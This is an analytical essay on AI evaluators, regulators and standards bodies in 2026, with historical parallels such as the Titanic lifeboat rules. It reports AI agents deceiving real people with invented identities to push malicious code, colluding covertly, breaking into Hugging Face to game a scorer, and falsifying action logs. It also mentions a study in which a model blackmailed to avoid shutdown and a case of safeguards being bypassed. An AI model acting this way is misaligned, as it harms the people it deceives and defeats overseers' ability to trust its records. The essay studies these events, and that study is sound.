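AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent tries to solve a security challenge over many steps without help. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the agents had been active on the open internet since 25 July.

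AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The 44 runs with other models had none. These percentages are weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

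In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

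AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the models. It had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Advances in capability had thus made the test unsafe to run, which is a different problem from a test that can no longer measure the model.

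AISI also admitted that it had not monitored the runs in real time and that it had misconfigured some of the instructions. The misconfiguration led agents to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within its limits, when it was not. AISI could have made this mistake with any model, but with a weaker one it would probably only have wasted a run.

Some outsiders blamed the institute. The software developer Simon Willison wrote the next day that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison (2026)). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI declined the magazine's requests for interviews and that the UK government did not make staff available. However, AISI was unusually open in writing. Within a week of discovering the incident, it published its figures and mistakes, and it planned to have METR review what had happened. Participants in Eiser and White's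 study rewarded this sort of candour.

AISI also argued that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour. The test produced important evidence, since AISI had never before seen a model try to deceive real people in this way. But AISI discovered the behaviour through general network monitoring, and the test had not been set up to look for it.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that AI companies log such events and open the most serious to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI soon let METR try such an investigation. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research made three visits of about two days each between 29 July and 16 August.

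Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week through the storage of a shared software repository. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

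Wijk and colleagues concluded from their investigation that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scoring program worked. The usual explanation, given by Freedman and Hadfield among others, had been that they wanted the answers to their test. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. They avoided using these answers because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating, although as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

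Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records examined by making one command look like another. The tampering was minor, but evaluators depend on these records to find out what an agent did. If more capable agents can falsify them thoroughly, an investigation after an incident may be no more reliable than the test that went wrong.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned remedies. The three investigators did not have time to read all the transcripts, which were very long and numbered more than a thousand, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident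 or hard to understand. However, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them more data after they questioned how complete the material was. It had originally planned only the first visit.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than 100 in the private version. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge knowing that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission speaks well of their honesty, but readers cannot tell which passages that concern changed.

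### From pledges to contracts

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give embedded evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September.

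*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that month that the White House wanted the industry to police itself. On 29 September President Trump presented a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". According to NPR, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed it, and their pledges included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC pointed out that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or how they would report.

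The companies and evaluators had to negotiate these points themselves. A week before the accord, OpenAI had published its own principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In mid-October, Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what assessors could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR responded with a public proposal that called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

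Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the agreement with METR the next day. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits.

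METR had accepted weaker terms until then. On 20 October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had prepared under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic block the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But an evaluator that knows a company can block its report may be more cautious from the first draft, and a statement about redactions would not reveal that caution. The new terms reduce that pressure, although Anthropic can still decide whether to work with METR again.

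### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the assessors published their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. The table compares these terms with those of two evaluators at Anthropic.

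| Evaluator | Company | Publication | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | No customer data, legally privileged material or model designs |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Anthropic must approve | Narrow scope |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | Cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
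| Transluce | OpenAI | One report, with redactions of non-public information | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Only METR's access at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei and Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR's work at OpenAI covers one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed.

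Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what outsiders have overlooked. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

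Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the investigation covers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was more favourable. He welcomed the choice of assessors and that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not fulfil Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, though he was glad that OpenAI was getting the extra help. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

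Apollo and Transluce secured the right to say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These disclosures will mainly help professional readers.

### Money and personal ties

The evaluators' resources grew along with their importance. In August, METR announced that it had received about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, CNBC reports. Donors may pay the commitments over several years, so the figures are not quite comparable, but the increase is still very large. METR nevertheless had fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it examines employ thousands.

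METR says it does not take payment from AI companies, but Accenture is taking payment from Anthropic. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test its safeguards and assess its models as embedded evaluators. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent and no settled system for funding independent evaluation existed, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

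Accenture has a separate agreement with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools by other businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the reputation of the products it is examining. When NPR asked about this, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture referred to the two companies' press releases, which did not address the conflict. The agreement doesn't show that Faculty's staff will soften their findings, but anyone relying on Accenture's verdict would need at least as much information as METR and Transluce provide in their published statements about their conflicts of interest.

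METR's ties to AI companies are mostly personal. It has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that some people working on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. It also acknowledges that access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

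Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and ties that would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. A month after the essay appeared, Anthropic gave up its veto. This only partly answers the objection about authority, because Anthropic let METR in by choice.

Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. That is a good reason for a young field to tolerate some evaluators who used to work with the people they assess, but a weaker reason to let evaluators investigate a company when they are close to its staff and others on the team could do the work.

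Critics have also objected to links between evaluators and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity. Evaluators who already expect a catastrophe might overstate a danger, whereas the other objections concern reasons to understate it, such as having friends at an AI company. The two biases would not reliably cancel out, and METR's answers about one may seem irrelevant to a reader who worries about the other.

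### Four days instead of twenty

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary disclosure standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It asks evaluators to describe the conditions they worked under and any conflicts of interest. SecureBio used it to report on its pre-release test of OpenAI's Astra model. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio, which had already reduced the scope of its work, received four.

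Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, attributes this to the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator that refuses a short deadline can lose the chance to test the model.

AEF-1 lets readers see that an evaluator reached a verdict in a fifth of the recommended time, and it makes evaluations easier to compare, but it gives evaluators no power to demand more time. Evaluators wrote the standard, and the forum's chair works at Transluce, so it is also the industry's own view of what it should disclose. In SecureBio's case, at least, the disclosure reflected badly on both SecureBio and OpenAI.

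### The dismissed OpenAI employees

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties, and warned that this could let OpenAI cut corners on safety. OpenAI disputed his description and said it was committed to embedded assessors and was finalising contracts with them, CNBC reports.

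The public statements do not settle who is right. They may not contradict each other, since an employee who gave an evaluator useful information could have broken a confidentiality policy by doing so. For evaluators, the effect on other employees may matter more than the reason for the dismissals. If staff think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, they will say less, and the evaluator won't know what it has missed.

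OpenAI's November agreements at least give such conversations a formal procedure. Apollo can talk to approved employees, but must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with others who approach it. This protects employees who follow the procedure, but someone with a complaint about OpenAI can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI has already approved that person.

### New weaknesses and old ones

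In 2026, people doubted both the ability and the integrity of evaluators, two of the qualities on which Mayer and colleagues base trust. The jump in AI capability directly caused some of the doubts about ability. AISI's procedures had seemed safe with weaker models. So many agents had produced so much material that METR's investigators needed AI agents to read the records. METR's time-horizon tasks had already become too easy for the best models. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models were becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching.

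Other doubts about evaluators' ability predate 2026. In July 2025, AISI researchers criticised many of the tests used to detect covert scheming by models. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, they objected that many of the studies relied on anecdotes, had no control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions. The researchers compared them to 1970s studies that were too quick to credit apes with sign language. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said the report showed that the method was designed to attract headlines.

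The best-known example was an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair if he shut it down. Most news reports did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like, and pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Other researchers objected that AISI's criticisms did not apply to every study. AISI acknowledged this in its paper and credited one earlier experiment with having a strong control condition.

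AISI's incident a year later answered some of the sceptics' objections, because an agent deceived people on the open internet during a test that nobody had designed to make it do so. The faulty instructions had left some agents with tasks that seemed impossible, much as Lynch had left Claude with few options, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task, and the incident did not show that the models had secret goals of their own. Alex Mallen told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence against longer-term aims in current models.

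A study without a control condition is flawed however capable the model is, so rapid progress in AI did not create this problem, though it may have made it harder to fix. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the blackmail study, told Transformer that evaluators should be better trained in experimental design, but that faster, less rigorous exploration is also needed because capabilities change quickly.

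The doubts about evaluators' integrity come mostly from arrangements that existed before 2026. METR was already working under non-disclosure agreements in 2024, and evaluators and developers had long belonged to the same small community. These ties drew more attention once the capability shift made the evaluators' findings matter to more people.

The jump in AI capability also made evaluators more dependent on AI companies. When unreleased models can do harm, evaluators have to test them inside the company, which requires the company's permission. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement forbids it from publishing the results.

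## How did governments and standards bodies fare when AI outran their rules?

Evaluators such as METR can publish findings but can't compel anyone to act on them. Governments can, and standards bodies write the requirements that others enforce. When AI outruns their rules, both have to decide whether to apply outdated rules and how quickly they can change them. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The US government made a company withdraw two models within hours, under criteria it has not published. NIST had to decide within days whether an AI-made discovery had weakened its cryptography standards.

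### Europe's missing standards

The AI Act sets only general requirements for high-risk systems. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure for software that screens job applicants. The EU fills in such details through harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, then lists the finished standards in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets a listed standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. A company may use another method, but it must then justify that method itself.

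Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried to certify a system while these standards were still missing. They chose software from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expressions, because the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk. In place of a standard, they used a catalogue of questions that Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, had completed before the Act was final. They examined only two of its six areas, reliability and fairness. In their first assessment, they found too little data to tell whether the software worked equally well for people of different races and ages. After they improved the data and retrained the software, it was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria in both areas.

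The exercise improved the software but gave it no legal standing, and Autischer and colleagues concluded that such catalogues can't replace harmonised standards. They were also assessing their own work, but an outside certifier would have lacked an agreed standard too. Without one, two notified bodies could reach opposite verdicts on the same product, and manufacturers would have a reason to look for the more lenient body.

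The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, The National Law Review reported that month.

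Rapid progress in AI probably explains only part of the delay. Standards committees are slow with any technology, and Autischer and colleagues report that the Commission had already revised the original deadline for the standards.

### Does delay save credibility or spend it?

The case for waiting is that a certificate without a standard behind it would mislead people. If the duties had applied in August 2026, notified bodies would have had to approve products against requirements that nobody had made specific. People in Pfeuffer's experiments trusted a favourable label that had no real criteria behind it, so the public would probably have trusted these certificates too. Few people notice a missed deadline, but a scandal over a certified product could have damaged the whole system, and if Slovic is right, the damage would have taken years to repair.

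AI systems are already in use whether or not anyone certifies them. Someone whom hiring software rejects in early 2027 will lack protections that the EU had promised for August 2026. Companies that prepared on time gained little, and those that waited got a postponement, so all of them have less reason to believe the next deadline. Until the rules apply, authorities also can't visibly punish breaches, which Knowles and Richards describe as a way to build trust.

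The technology will also keep changing. If METR's time horizons continue to double about every four months, the best models' horizons will grow roughly sixteenfold between August 2026 and December 2027. This growth matters less for a simple credit-scoring model than for an AI agent that handles a whole recruitment process, but companies may well have replaced simple models with agents by then.

Delay seems defensible to avoid meaningless certificates, if the EU uses the time to finish the standards and make them easy to revise. A second postponement would be much harder to defend. The effect on the EU's standing is hard to measure because no survey has tracked trust in CEN, CENELEC or the AI Office through the delay. Germans strongly preferred safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, so they would probably dislike a postponement for the sake of industry if they heard about it. Autischer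 and colleagues describe uncertainty as the main problem for companies, which can't yet know exactly what they will have to prove.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, that the Trump administration has created a licensing system for advanced AI models in practice, though not in law. The president's executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a framework by 1 August for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Just Security, a website on law and national security, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have imposed compulsory licensing without authority from Congress.

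Ten days later the government stopped a model that was already on sale. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes how the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

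The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders said the same in an open letter. A White House official said anonymously that export controls had been a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

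Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms privately, so other developers could not tell what the government would expect of them.

OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6 without waiting for an order. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release the model only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This is the best evidence for Conner's description. Fable 5 had by then been unavailable for two weeks, and a company that has just seen this happen to a competitor is unlikely to treat a request as optional.

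The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers or who may read it. Conner adds that it is unclear whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments. If they may not, the UK's AISI could lose its early access to American models, which would make it much less useful as a second opinion.

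The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. So even if the government reviews American models well, its approval will reveal little about the safety of the open models Americans can download.

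### Can a secret decision build trust?

The June order could have lowered trust in the government even if Fable 5 was too dangerous to leave in use, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the decision was sound or political. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the objection that officials had relied on no formal test or agreed threshold. Officials were also already in conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in March.

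Bayes' rule shows how this works. Imagine an observer who thinks it equally likely that the government acts for safety reasons or for political ones. A government that cared about safety would have had, say, a 30% chance of stopping Fable 5, and one that wanted to punish Anthropic a 60% chance. After the order, the chance that the government acts for safety reasons is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 33%

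The observer now trusts the government less than before, even though the decision was correct. Now suppose that the government also publishes convincing test results, which it could do for 80% of the models it stopped for safety reasons but only 10% of those it stopped for political ones. The chance becomes

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.15 = 80%

These percentages are invented, and someone who already trusted the government would start from a higher figure. Others may have liked seeing the government use its power, much as Slovic's participants welcomed a local board that could close the nuclear plant. But an opaque decision can do little to persuade people who have doubts, and later events rarely show that a safety decision was right, because people don't see an attack that was prevented.

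The government can't publish instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards, but it could publish its criteria and procedure and let an independent reviewer examine the secret evidence. The risk that developers would design their models to stay just below a published limit is a weak argument for keeping the whole framework secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* acknowledges that developers can get around limits on computing power with more efficient methods or further training. It proposes using such a limit only to decide which models to examine, and combining it with tests for dangerous abilities and the authority to update the criteria. That approach would work whether the limit was public or classified.

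### CAISI's awkward position

Before June, American oversight of new models depended mainly on developers cooperating with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers now do the same. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, praises these tests as rigorous and prefers them to a compulsory "choke point", which it expects any later administration to use as a political weapon.

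The Fable 5 order made CAISI's role harder to understand. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release. But a different bureau of the department stopped the model, apparently because of a report from a private company. CAISI may have missed the weakness or judged it acceptable, or its superiors may not have consulted it. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and each would reflect differently on CAISI's competence and influence.

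Developers may also become more guarded with a testing body whose parent department can take their products off the market, but they now have a much stronger reason to stay on good terms with it. Neither effect would show that CAISI's judgement had improved or worsened.

PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in late June that some in the wider industry longed for a return to Biden-style regulation, although the industry had backed Trump heavily. Less is known about how the public reacted. Pew's survey came before the order, but the partisan reversal it found suggests that many people would have judged the order by who issued it.

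The White House's September accord on outside evaluators was also voluntary. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Mandatory audits would give evaluators some of the authority they lack. But auditors also need standards to audit against, and Europe's experience suggests that writing those may take longer than passing the law.

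### An AI-made attack on NIST's standards

NIST certifies cryptography in this case, not AI. Governments, banks and browser makers use its standards to choose encryption methods, and few of these users could judge the mathematics themselves. In August 2024, NIST published its first three standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key and ML-DSA to sign documents and software. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare.

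Nobody has proved that these methods are secure. Cryptographers trust them because many capable people have tried to break them and failed. When AI becomes better at breaking them than those people were, the earlier failures count for less as evidence of security, just as a certifier's old verdicts count for less after a capability shift.

NIST had an early warning in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakened a signature scheme called HAWK. HAWK was only a candidate for a NIST standard, but it had passed two rounds of expert review, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. Its designers, who had known of the attack since June, withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public.

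The discovery of 30 November concerned standards already in use. Anthropic published four papers of results found by an internal Claude model, and one of them gave a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

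n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each building block of the lattice, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is an expression that grows like a power of k. The important point is how slowly this grows with n. If the time an attack needs is 2^n, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises it from 2^256 steps to 2^512. If it is n^(log n), with logarithms to base 2, the same change raises it only from 2^64 to 2^81. Larger blocks therefore add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

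The standards, however, keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding more blocks, not by using larger ones. The factors that the simple comparison leaves out also mean that the real attack would need an enormous amount of computation. The review group estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the two standards. Older attacks would need vastly less computation, but still far more than is feasible.

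### Three days to a verdict

Anthropic had shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November, and the US government saw drafts before publication. The review group, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as 21 independent cryptographers, published its assessment on the same day as the papers. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would break the older systems. It also urged NIST to standardise methods based on different mathematics, even if they were less efficient. On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its standards.

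By itself, that statement is weak evidence, since a standards body would probably want to express confidence either way. The review group's assessment is stronger evidence because the group published the estimate behind its conclusion, which other cryptographers can check. The group did have a conflict of interest. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that one member, Vadim Lyubashevsky, works at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards. But Anthropic, which had found the attack and had no obvious reason to play it down, agreed that it posed no practical threat, and so did Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

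Cryptographers could compare the effort an attack requires with the level of security a standard is meant to provide, and they found an enormous gap. AI evaluators rarely have such a clear measure, and METR has no similar figure for how far a model is from being dangerous. Cryptographers also expect their certificates to expire. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, writes that cryptography is "designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence", and the review group advised users to build systems that let them replace any one method quickly. According to Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist quoted in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), only attempts to break cryptography with the best AI models would make people trust it more.

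NIST kept its standing with other authorities and with companies. The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance on 2 December that left the lattice standards in place. CNA's *Anthropic, others support US post-quantum encryption guidance* reports that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, backed the move to NIST's standards the same day. Anthropic had published its attack two days earlier.

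The public heard a more confusing story, because rumours had spread for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, an older method that protects much of the internet. Non-specialists, who couldn't simply wait for the papers as experts could, had to decide which strangers on social media to believe. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to individuals like him to reassure people.

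### Why it is too early to call this a success

The review group called its assessment initial. It expects someone to improve the attack soon but does not know whether improvements will ever threaten the standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run. NIST can still be right about today's standards, even if they don't last as long as it had hoped. The review group also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices. These run on ordinary computers and build on a mathematical result from OpenAI, but they are only slightly faster than exponential.

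AI companies may have made more serious discoveries that are not yet public. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. It was unclear at the time whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers, though the NSA referred to more than one company. On 5 December Chowdhary (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had come across weaknesses in internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. Few people can yet judge how serious these weaknesses are, so for now the public has to rely on official reassurance, much as it did with Fable 5.

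NIST also plans to retire older, quantum-vulnerable methods sooner than planned, but it gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until the end of 2031 for digital signatures and until 2035 for most of the rest. NIST took three days to publicly reaffirm its standards. If a better attack forces NIST to withdraw a standard, users may need years to replace it, and attackers will be able to read the encrypted data they have stored in the meantime.

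## What happened when products outgrew their safety tests?

Long before AI, certifiers fell behind the products they checked. The *Titanic* exceeded the requirements of the British lifeboat rules of 1912, thousands of mortgage securities held the highest credit rating shortly before they collapsed, and Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests for years. The certifiers all kept their roles afterwards, mainly because laws and contracts still depended on them, though some lost some control over the tests.

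### A lifeboat table that stopped at 10,000 tons

In 1912, the number of lifeboats a British passenger ship had to carry was set by a table that the Board of Trade, a government department, had issued in 1894. The requirement depended on the ship's gross tonnage (a measure of its internal volume), regardless of how many people were aboard. It rose with tonnage up to the last row, "10,000 and upwards", where every ship needed at least 16 boats under davits, the small cranes that lower them, with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. An emigrant ship such as the *Titanic* also needed extra boats or rafts with three-quarters of that capacity, bringing the total to 9,625 cubic feet, or 962 places at 10 cubic feet each.

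The *Titanic* measured 46,328 tons. About 1,500 people died when it sank on its first voyage. The judge Lord Mersey led the official investigation. The table shows figures from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Board of Trade's Administration*.

| | People |
|---|---|
| Places required if the Board had approved the ship's watertight compartments | 756 |
| Places required under the 1894 rules | 962 |
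| Places the ship carried | 1,178 |
| People aboard | 2,201 |
| People the ship could lawfully carry | 3,547 |

The last row of the table was out of date from the start, because the largest emigrant ship of 1894, the *Lucania*, already measured 12,952 tons. The Board's officials had seen this before. In 1886 a committee of them pointed out that an 1855 law required a ship carrying 1,200 people to have boats for only 216. Parliament passed a new law in 1888, which led to the 1894 table. If the Board had raised the last row in proportion to tonnage, the *Titanic* would have needed about 4,460 lifeboat places, more than enough for everyone it could lawfully carry.

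Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry why he had not changed the table. He said that Atlantic travel had an excellent safety record, that larger ships were stronger and had better watertight compartments, and that agreed routes and wireless telegraphy had made collisions less likely and rescue easier. He thought a crew could not launch more than about 16 boats quickly, and that extra boats would need extra sailors who would have no other work. Shipowners were also already providing more than the law required, so he saw no reason for the state to interfere.

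Mersey saw "much force" in this explanation but ruled that it did not justify the delay. He drew the opposite conclusion from the owners' generosity, which he thought showed that they knew the rule was inadequate. Chalmers's appeal to the safety record was weak because much of that record came from smaller ships. His point about compartments was weaker still. He had accepted fewer lifeboats because ships were divided into compartments, but according to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels*, his department apparently had no power to supervise how builders did this.

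However, he was partly right about the boats. Only about 710 people survived, so more than 450 lifeboat places went unused, and extra boats would not have saved everyone without a faster, better organised evacuation.

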